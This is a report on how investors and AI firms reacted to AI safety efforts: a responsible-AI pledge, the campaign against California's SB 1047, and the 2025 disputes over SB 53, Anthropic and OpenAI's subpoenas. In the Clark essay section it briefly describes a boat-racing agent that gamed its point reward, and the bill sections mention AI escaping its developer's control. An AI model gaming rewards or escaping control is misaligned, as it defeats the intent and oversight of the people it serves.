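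Other critics told PYMNTS' reporters or posted online that venture capitalists were not equipped to audit AI models, and that much of the pledge's language was about protecting investors and their limited partners from risk. Analytics India Magazine's *Why are VCs Getting Generative AI Wrong?* complained that investors were "interfering with the ecosystem". Most of the article covers investors' poor record in forecasting technology markets, which is a reason to doubt their judgment of AI products as well. The signatories could answer the objection about auditing, because the protocol was written for startups to use themselves and did not require investors to inspect models.

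An op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, which Andreessen Horowitz republished on its website, made the familiar argument that AI rules protect large companies from startups and open-source rivals. It was about regulation in general, not this pledge. Companies have to bear the costs of a law, but startups could ignore RIL's pledge, at least unless their investors insisted on it. Startups that wanted to follow it got free instructions.

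The signatories also expected the pledge to make them money. Shahin Farshchi, a partner at Lux Capital, told Axios that his firm wanted people to adopt its companies' AI widely, and that they would do so only if they felt assured about it. Wagner had similarly told Fortune in October that startups need customers and customers need to trust what they buy. This argument explains why venture firms might sign a pledge without pressure from Washington, though they would be expected to say this about their own pledge.

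Taneja replied to the critics on 15 November, the day after the launch. According to PYMNTS, he emphasized the importance of open-source AI, warned against overregulation of the kind some in the European Union had proposed, and promised that the government would hear from founders at every stage, not just companies with offices in Washington. He also distinguished a company's internal governance from regulation, and did so again in remarks that MeriTalk reported, describing his approach as "less about regulation" than about self-regulation and restoring trust.

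His reply was conciliatory in tone but did not withdraw or change any of the five commitments. It probably could not have satisfied all the critics. Torenberg said he supported self-regulation and agreed that it might prevent clumsy laws. He suggested that the accelerationists write their own standards. In his view, much of the hostility came from a dislike of Taneja's broader "responsible tech" outlook, which critics found "too European" and too negative about technology. He gave the example of a campaign for "responsible self-driving cars". Nobody wants irresponsible ones, but people who want to ban the cars could use the slogan. The lives the cars would save are also harder to picture than the accidents. Someone who saw the pledge this way would object to it whatever the five commitments contained.

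### What became of the pledge and the firms

RIL survived the criticism. In April 2024 it published a guide to elections for startups, and in December an article about the presidential election results. The titles of its later newsletter posts do not mention the AI pledge. Impala's *RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LABS INC*, a profile written for people who follow grants, listed carrying out the commitments and recruiting more members among RIL's goals. The MacArthur Foundation, which helped fund RIL's general running costs, described a coalition of more than 50 companies. That number covers companies that accepted RIL's broader principles, so it doesn't show whether firms joined or left the AI pledge.

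Founders do not appear to have avoided General Catalyst, the pledge's best-known signatory, in the period that followed. In June 2024 it led a funding round of about €600 million for Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, the kind of AI that the pledge's critics wanted to protect. Andreessen Horowitz had led Mistral's previous round six months earlier and was a major shareholder. In October 2024 General Catalyst announced about $8 billion in new capital, which suggests that the pledge did not put off its limited partners either.

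IVP also kept meeting AI startups. In March 2024 its partner Karthik Ramakrishnan told Fortune (2024) that he was looking for companies that would reinvent how people work instead of making them slightly more productive. The same article described an incentive for startups to exaggerate their AI to get meetings with investors. Founders competing for meetings this way could not easily boycott several dozen firms.

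However, large firms like these could most easily withstand a few refusals. A small signatory might have lost a promising deal without learning why. The signatories' later investments show that no boycott crippled them, but they may still have faced a few private refusals.

It is hard to tell whether the pledge changed how the signatories invested, because nobody was responsible for checking. Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm that signed, had a framework for judging the risks of AI startups. But The Logic reported that the firm had introduced it with the Vector Institute, a Toronto research center, about two weeks before the pledge came out.

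Other investors continued to make public promises about AI. In March 2024 Ron Conway's firm SV Angel published an open letter whose signatories promised to build AI that would improve people's lives. The promise was so vague that opponents of regulation had little to object to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared the letter approvingly, while TechTarget criticized it for lacking practical steps.

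More detailed work on the subject has since moved to specialist groups. In November 2025 more than 70 North American venture firms and limited partners attended a meeting on responsible AI at Stanford, according to ReframeVenture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025). ReframeVenture organized the meeting and also helped produce tools for investors to assess AI companies, which Project Liberty's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* describes. Investors can attend a meeting or use these tools without putting their firm's name on a public list, so they avoid the risk that the signatories took in 2023.

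## SB 1047: how investors organised startups against a safety bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most expensive AI models for catastrophic risks. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator urged startup founders to fight it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Supporters of the bill accuse the two firms of frightening founders with false claims, above all that founders could go to jail. Even the firms' harshest critics rarely accuse them of threatening to cut off founders' funding.

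### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. He amended it repeatedly, so people arguing about it were often describing different versions. Both houses approved the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in late August.

SB 1047 applied only to "covered models", meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could change the numbers of operations from 2027, but *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that it could not change the dollar amounts. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory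 statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July to the two firms, Wiener (2024) wrote that no publicly released model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

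The developer had to publish the plan, with trade secrets removed, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill prohibited the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which made it stricter than a law that only requires tests and reports. But it did not require a license or limit the size of models.

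The bill also barred developers from preventing or punishing employees' reports to the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a model they had good reason to think dangerous. The protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and it applied even if the developer had broken no law. Legislators strengthened it in the summer of 2024, shortly after Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticize the company or else lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI said it had removed those terms. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* noted that the technology companies fighting the bill said little about its whistleblower protections.

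The bill would have let the attorney general fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the attorney general could still have asked a court for damages or an order to comply. In his July letter, Wiener described narrower powers, under which the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe.

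### Would a small startup have been covered?

A hypothetical startup has raised $6 million and plans to spend $2 million of it on computing power. If it trained its own model, its spending would be 2% of the $100 million threshold, so the bill wouldn't apply.

If the startup had instead downloaded an open-weight model large enough to be covered and spent the $2 million fine-tuning it, it would not have had to write a safety plan, hire an auditor or sign anything. Those duties fell on the "developer", which the bill defined as whoever trained the original model or fine-tuned it above a $10 million threshold. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi gave readers the same test and added that companies renting out very large computer clusters had some duties too.

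Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that technical progress would soon bring many smaller developers within the bill's scope. According to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, an early version did have this problem, because it would have covered more models as computing became cheaper. Wiener added the $100 million condition in June to fix it. After that, cheaper computing would have shrunk the bill's reach. If prices halved, a model that had cost $120 million to train would cost $60 million and no longer be covered.

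Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener on 2 August that even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs, and that several of its own companies had raised more than that to pay for training. The bill could have covered a few very well-funded startups, but only if they spent that much on a single model. The firm's argument about fine-tuning was stronger, because the clause it quoted had no minimum cost. The $10 million threshold appears in the final text.

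### The campaign

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from February, and startups became vocal in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, said he and others had spoken to Wiener's office early on and went public because the changes did not satisfy them. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz were already criticizing the bill by then, but founders like Lengerich appear to have formed their objections independently.

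The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. On 19 June Andreessen Horowitz published its interview with Midha, who told founders and engineers to read the bill, phone their state Assembly members and post about it online. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the firm also set up a website, Stop SB 1047, with a form letter for voters to send.

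Y Combinator published its own letter within days. More than 140 founders of AI startups signed it, according to Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024), which quoted Politico's count. They argued that people who misuse a model, rather than its developers, should be responsible for the harm. They also thought the bill could apply to ordinary software such as Google's search algorithm. Wiener answered that ordinary software would fall far below the bill's cost and computing thresholds.

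Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter "grassroots" and said it came from founders in less than 48 hours. Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Lowe Fights for `Little Tech’ After Google Battle* (2024) later listed "orchestrating a California pressure campaign" among Lowe's duties. Both descriptions may be accurate, because an accelerator can organize a letter that founders are happy to sign.

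Some founders may have signed only to stay on good terms with Y Combinator, and the list of names wouldn't show it. But nobody has reported that Y Combinator pressed founders to sign or treated anyone worse for refusing. It has funded thousands of companies, so most of its founders didn't sign. It also hosted a talk by Wiener for founders in July. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, which is critical of the opposition campaign, reports that many founders at a party celebrating the veto were genuinely worried about open-source AI.

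The venture capitalists' trade association joined the opposition later. On 6 August NVCA (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that California's AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020 and that the bill would drive some of them away. The association seems to have been working from an old draft, because it placed the bill's proposed regulator in the state's technology department, while Goldman had reported three weeks earlier that the regulator would belong to a different agency. On 12 September NVCA asked Newsom to veto the bill.

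By then academics and members of Congress were making similar arguments. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known as the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community". Eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported. Lovely's *Lies and deception* notes that Pelosi cited Li and the congressional letter, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members when it came out against the bill.

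Lovely objected that the shutdown rule had never applied to models outside the developer's control, so it could not have shut down open models that others had downloaded. The bill's final text confirms this. Lovely also pointed out that Li's article did not mention Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her new company, which was worth about $1 billion. The article should have disclosed this, but the investment is poor evidence that Li was saying what her investors wanted. By early June she had called the bill "troubling" because she feared it would concentrate AI in a few large companies, and academics who depend on open models have their own reasons to worry about that.

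The private appeals to Newsom are harder to document. Lovely reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist. Astral Codex Ten published an account of the fight based on anonymous sources who had supported the bill. It said the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, "apparently lobbied against the bill". It described Garry Tan and the investor Reid Hoffman as suspected of having similar influence. None of this shows what they told the governor or whether it changed his mind. Newsom had warned against overregulating AI at a public event in May, before most of the campaign.

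Lobbying the governor also does not count as pressure on supporters of AI safety in this report, because it was meant to defeat the bill and did supporters no harm beyond its loss.

### Could founders have gone to jail?

The most disputed claim in the campaign was in Y Combinator's letter, which warned that the bill's perjury provision meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Midha likewise said in an interview that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time" to advance AI. But the introduction to that interview, on the same page, more accurately stated that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator.

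That summer's version of the bill would have required developers of covered models to file a certificate with the state, under penalty of perjury, describing the critical harms a model might reasonably cause and the risk that their safety plan would fail to prevent them.

Wiener called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false" and a "scare tactic". He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, for example on a driver's license application. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury, even if the misuse led to a disaster. Wiener added that startups did not have to file the certificate.

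In its reply, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. It did not defend the claim that failing to anticipate misuse was a crime. It objected that nobody can swear to a forecast with confidence. An executive would have to decide which dangers to list and how to describe them, and might be prosecuted for leaving out some unlikely catastrophe. Lawyers would therefore tell companies to list every conceivable risk, it argued, which would make the certificates useless. The firm also said it knew of no earlier case in which software developers had to certify the risks of an unreleased product under penalty of perjury.

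Lengerich had made a similar point to Bloomberg Law in June. He said perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but a developer can't know how a judge and jury ten years later will interpret a prediction about a new technology. *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* argued that even leading researchers did not know what harms a model might cause, so developers would feel they were taking a huge personal risk.

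These objections to the drafting are reasonable, and slightly stronger than Wiener allowed, because California's penal code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a lie. An executive who swore that a model could not help anyone build a weapon, without knowing whether it could, might have faced prosecution. But the certificate required an assessment of risk, and an executive who gave an honest estimate and labeled it as one would have faced little legal risk.

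Y Combinator's version was therefore wrong, and the error mattered to the people who signed it because almost none of them would ever have filed a certificate. The issue had disappeared by the end of August. The final text required a statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, without the words "under penalty of perjury", and the penalties it listed for developers were civil.

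Supporters of SB 1047 often cite the claim that it would send founders to jail as proof that investors intimidated founders. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* noted that the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had counted the claim among many "misrepresentations" of the bill. The claim was public criticism of the bill. It gave founders who believed it a reason to oppose SB 1047, but it did not punish anyone for supporting the bill.

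### What the fight cost supporters

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety faced the best-documented consequences. The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. The bill required outside audits, which might create a market for Gray Swan's products. On 17 July, the day after the company's public launch, Friedman argued in *California’s Controversial AI Bill* that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest.

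Hendrycks replied that the audits would only check whether developers had done what they promised, as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer audits. The article argued that auditors would still need test results, which a tool like Gray Swan's could supply. Its editor later corrected its description of the bill's rules for auditors.

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on the bill. Astral Codex Ten first valued the shares at about $20 million, then corrected itself. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million figure came from shares in Elon Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down.

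Public criticism led to a financial loss in this case. It comes close to a carried-out penalty, since the loss is documented and followed from his support for the bill. But nobody took the shares from him, and Gray Swan's announcement doesn't show that any investor withdrew money. The question was also fair to ask about someone who helped write a law and owned part of a company in the same field, and the bill's supporters asked the same kind of question about Li.

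An anonymous person working on the bill told Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that Senator Wiener had "lost a lot of relationships and political partners" over it. If someone cut him off because of the bill, that would be a carried-out penalty, since he lost access to people he had worked with. However, the source named none of the people involved, and politicians who take on a powerful industry in their own district expect to lose some allies.

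In the one account of an investor influencing a company's position, the investor was Amazon, not a venture firm, and the company was Anthropic. According to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, safety-minded employees wanted Anthropic to support the bill, while Amazon disliked its rules requiring cloud companies to check the identity of large customers. Anthropic ended up "somewhat in the middle" to please both. It asked for major changes in July and supported the bill more openly after Wiener made some of them. The account gives no source for what Amazon told Anthropic. It also describes no threat to withdraw investment, though a large shareholder's objections can influence a company without one.

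No founder, academic or investor in these accounts says that anyone threatened their funding because they supported SB 1047. Lovely's two articles accuse Andreessen Horowitz of lying repeatedly, and Astral Codex Ten calls the firm's campaign confrontational and dishonest. These writers had sources inside the campaign for the bill and every reason to report such a threat if they had heard of one, which suggests that threats were not common knowledge among the bill's organizers. This is weaker evidence about founders, who might have kept a private warning to themselves.

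Some supporters could speak freely because their income did not depend on the bill's opponents. Aaronson, a university professor, explained in *In Support of SB 1047* that he had worked for OpenAI without being offered shares or asked to sign a promise not to criticize it, so the company had no power over him. More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also backed the bill, according to Lovely, although the first three companies opposed it or had asked for changes. These researchers risked more than Aaronson, but they had more protection than a founder looking for money, because skilled AI researchers were in such demand that most could have found another job quickly.

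### The opponents' substantive case

Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", as Goldman reported. But several of their objections were about its content, and the final text dealt with some of them. For example, Andreessen Horowitz complained that competitors could use public records requests to obtain a developer's confidential safety documents, and the final version exempted safety plans and audit reports from such requests.

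The objection that mattered most to startups was about open models. A founder who understood that the bill didn't cover their company could still sensibly oppose it, because the company might depend on a free model from a developer that was covered. Meta can't control what other people do with a model after releasing it. If Meta could be liable for their modifications, it might stop releasing its best models, and startups would have to pay for closed ones. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* agrees that the bill would have discouraged Meta from releasing open-weight models, even though the shutdown rule did not apply to them.

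Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, but the bill can't have been the cause because California had never enforced it.

Andreessen Horowitz and the AI researcher Andrew Ng wanted the law to focus on harmful uses of AI instead of the models themselves, much as Andreessen had proposed in 2023. The same model can write advertisements or malicious code. Supporters of the bill thought this approach wouldn't work in the worst cases. Astral Codex Ten asked whether a terrorist group that fine-tuned Meta's model could be expected to comply with California regulations. If not, the law could usefully regulate only the company that trained the model.

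Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, supported making developers more accountable but said the bill treated public institutions, charities and groups of researchers that train large models as if they were big companies. In 2024 few such groups could spend $100 million on one model, but a publicly funded project might have reached that amount later.

Opponents also feared regulatory capture, in which large companies end up controlling the regulator. The bill exempted small firms, and House Science Committee Democrats argued that if only a few companies had to comply, those companies could shape the rules to protect their own position. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which counts against the idea that they had designed it for their own benefit. Opponents could still be right that the companies would have learned to exploit it.

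Finally, the investors said the bill would drive companies out of California. Wiener answered that it would apply to anyone doing business in the state, as California's privacy law does, so companies could not avoid it by moving to Texas. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill's text did not mention doing business in California, and that courts generally presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. The final definition of a developer still did not mention it, so a court might have had to decide whether the law covered companies that left.

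Astral Codex Ten looked at share prices for evidence of economic harm. Prediction markets had given the bill about a one-in-three chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI companies' share prices by about a third of the damage investors expected it to cause. If investors expected the bill to cut Nvidia's value by 9%, for instance, its shares should have risen about 3%. The shares of Nvidia, Google's parent company and two other large firms rose about 0.5% on average, the same as the overall market.

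That is decent evidence that investors did not expect the bill to greatly harm the largest companies. It is much weaker evidence about startups, whose shares don't trade publicly. Astral Codex Ten argued that harm to startups would have shown up in the share price of Nvidia, which sells them chips, but small startups buy only a tiny part of what Nvidia makes.

### Polls and the veto

Both sides said that Californians agreed with them. Opponents published a poll that Astral Codex Ten criticised for describing the bill mainly through its opponents' arguments. It parodied the poll's question as asking whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would "DEVASTATE INNOVATION" and create a "GIANT BUREAUCRACY". Transformer cited polls on the other side in which 77% of Californians supported the bill.

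The two camps then agreed on a fair description of the bill for another poll, which found 62% in favor and 25% against. This is the most useful figure because neither side chose the wording alone. Support was 15 points lower than the 77%, which suggests that supporters had also benefited from how they asked the question, but both polls show a clear majority in favor. Astral Codex Ten reported strong support among technology workers too, but most of them are employees, so this is weak evidence of what founders thought.

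The legislature passed the bill by 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate's final vote. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models and might give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous. He shared the investors' worry about holding back innovation, but his veto message did not repeat their main argument, that the bill would burden small developers. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone had opposed the bill for regulating too few models, and suspected that Newsom wanted to repay his donors without admitting it, but offered no evidence of such an exchange.

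The same day, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise the state on AI rules and named Li first. Senator Wiener's office responded that the veto left companies that are building extremely powerful technology under no binding restrictions from US policymakers, because voluntary commitments cannot be enforced.

Some of the bill's supporters warned that the industry would regret its victory, because the next bill would be much stricter and would come from unions and other groups more hostile to technology. Astral Codex Ten, which had supported SB 1047, described a few of these messages as "maybe slightly threatening". The messages warned of tougher laws for the industry, not of lost money or work for any particular founder.

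Martin Casado, another general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, drew the most criticism of any investor for his behavior after the veto. The bill's supporters already distrusted him. In November 2023 the firm had told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why an AI model does what it does, had been solved. Casado later retracted the claim but kept it pinned on his Twitter page, according to Lovely. Astral Codex Ten contrasted his remarks about the veto with those of opponents who had been gracious in victory. It did not accuse him of threatening the bill's supporters, so by its account the remarks were at most public criticism.

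## The October 2025 accusations against Anthropic and safety nonprofits

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that suited it. The same week, small nonprofits complained that OpenAI was using a lawsuit to demand their private documents because it suspected that its rival Elon Musk was backing them. Both disputes involved SB 53, a California AI safety law that Governor Newsom had signed on 29 September.

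### Clark's essay and Sacks's post

On 13 October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a conference talk (Clark, 2025). He recalled seeing frightening shapes in a dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding clothes on a chair. He argued that with AI, the light reveals real creatures, and that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that the creatures are only clothes.

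Clark described an experiment that he and Dario Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It drove in circles instead of finishing the race, hitting the same high-scoring barrel and setting the boat on fire each time. Clark thought language models trained to be helpful could go wrong in the same way. He also worried that AI had begun writing parts of the software used to build its successors.

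His proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted developers to listen to unions and religious leaders, and he wanted the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving AI systems. He did not mention SB 53 or any other bill. But he wrote that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit a crisis.

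Sacks responded to Clark the next day by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Pietsch's (2025) *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

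Clark was certainly trying to alarm people, and he said he was "deeply afraid" himself. He had been writing about the boat for years before Anthropic existed, so he probably didn't invent the fear to help the company. But a sincere fear can still benefit the company, so whether Sacks's charge is true depends mostly on what the laws Anthropic supported would do.

### Which investors took sides

Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman said Greylock had invested in the company. Hoffman also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to release AI safely, and criticized unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against President Trump.

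Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to impose AI laws on the whole country. Hoffman and Musk had money at stake, so their opinions are weak evidence of what investors without a stake thought.

Sacks and Krishnan criticized Anthropic and its allies in these posts, but neither called for a boycott. However, Sacks worked for the government, and Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, so the company had more reason to worry about his criticism than about an ordinary investor's.

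Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. When Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had led to federal scrutiny of the company, he answered that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had just approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as Trump's enemy. Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" and criticized the administration's policy on chip exports to China, as Nolan reported, so the dispute was about more than safety laws.

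Amodei replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), in which he quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly and listed the company's work for the government. He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". That December he met administration officials and senators from both parties. Jones (2025) described the trip as an attempt to mend relations in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. None of these accounts identifies a contract or customer that Anthropic had lost because of Sacks's post.

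### Who pays for SB 53

Senator Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the new bill required much less. It doesn't prohibit releasing dangerous models, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The penalties are civil, so the law gives no basis for the 2024 claim that founders could go to jail.

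The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer's duties depend on its computing power and revenue.

| Company | Main duties |
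|---|---|
| Builds on another company's model and uses less than 10²⁶ computing operations of its own to train it further | None |
| Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
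| Trains such a model, with annual revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety plan, publish summaries of risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company |

Most startups are in the first row. A founder with $3 million in revenue who sells software built on Claude, or one who fine-tunes a free model on a modest budget, has nothing to file. Amodei wrote that the law exempts every company with revenue below $500 million. That overstates the exemption, because a young laboratory that has raised billions and sold almost nothing could still have the lighter duties in the second row. Those duties mostly involve publishing facts that developers normally include when they announce a model.

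Anthropic says it supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and proposed an early version of it. A company trying to use the bill against startups would have opposed that exemption. The revenue threshold also rose from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was before the legislature, which took more companies out of the strictest category.

The law could still help Anthropic against a different group of competitors. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other leading developers already followed. If complying cost $5 million a year, a rival that had just reached $500 million in revenue and had never published a safety plan would spend 1% of its revenue on it. Anthropic, which was then earning at a rate of $7 billion a year, would spend 0.07% and had already done much of the work. That is a real but small advantage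 over companies that are hardly startups.

Anthropic openly wanted the law to bind its competitors, for the usual reason that careful developers would otherwise be at a disadvantage. Binding them would also benefit a company that already spends heavily on safety. The fines are too small to matter much to either side. That October, Anthropic's revenue was about $1 million every 75 minutes.

Sacks had a better argument about state laws in general. Earlier in 2025 Anthropic had opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. Its defeat left states free to pass laws that Anthropic hadn't helped write, including ones with no exemption for startups. A founder selling software in 50 states could reasonably worry about that. But the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1, so it is hard to hold one company "principally responsible". Amodei also said he would prefer a single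 national standard, and objected that the proposal didn't include one.

Opponents of SB 1047 had warned that officials could later extend that bill to smaller companies. SB 53 makes that harder. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to change which developers were covered, and a state agency can now only recommend that legislators make changes. Anthropic had said it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, so it did not get everything it asked for.

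### OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, co-sponsored SB 53. One evening in August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the law before describing the details in a series of posts on 10 October. He said in an interview for *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) that he had not wanted a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

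A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In a US federal lawsuit, either side's lawyers can send one to people outside the case without first asking a judge, and a court can punish anyone who ignores it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware explained in an unrelated case that the lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid placing an undue burden on the recipient. If the recipient objects in writing, the lawyers who sent the subpoena have to ask a judge to enforce it.

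OpenAI sent its subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Musk, who helped found the company and had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. OpenAI had countersued, accusing him of harassment. Evidence that he was secretly paying OpenAI's critics could have helped its case.

At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* named Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and the Future of Life Institute among them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also received one, delivered to the Oklahoma home of its founder, Tyler Johnston.

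OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the company's nine requests to Encode, and Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces them. Most were about Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid for OpenAI. Three went much further, asking for the names of all Encode's donors, with amounts and dates; everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance; and "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

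Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether commercial competitors were working with Encode. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon found it odd for a safety organization to side with Musk when its funding was not "fully disclosed". He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers start by asking for "all" documents, then negotiate. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quoted OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary accusing the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their donors.

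Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He wrote that a question about Musk might have been fair, but OpenAI had also asked for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Johnston said he would have been happy to answer a question about Musk's money with "man I wish".

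Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, made the most detailed case against Kwon's explanation. He wrote that Encode's brief did not make the group a party to the lawsuit and already included information about its funders. Three other recipients, including the Midas Project and Ekō, had filed no brief. Like Encode, they had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and all of the groups had also criticized Musk. Page was not a neutral observer, since he had worked with several of them on one of those campaigns.

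OpenAI had some grounds for asking about Musk, who gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But that doesn't explain why it needed Encode's messages about a California bill. The journalist Timothy Lee had covered such cases for 20 years and had never seen a company do this. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. This would fit the breadth of the requests, though Kwon defended the requests instead of blaming the lawyers.

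There is stronger evidence that OpenAI singled out these groups for opposing its restructuring than for supporting safety laws. All the groups Page discussed had opposed the restructuring, while the Midas Project's subpoena did not mention SB 53. Encode had opposed the restructuring and supported safety laws, so its case is not evidence for one motive over the other.

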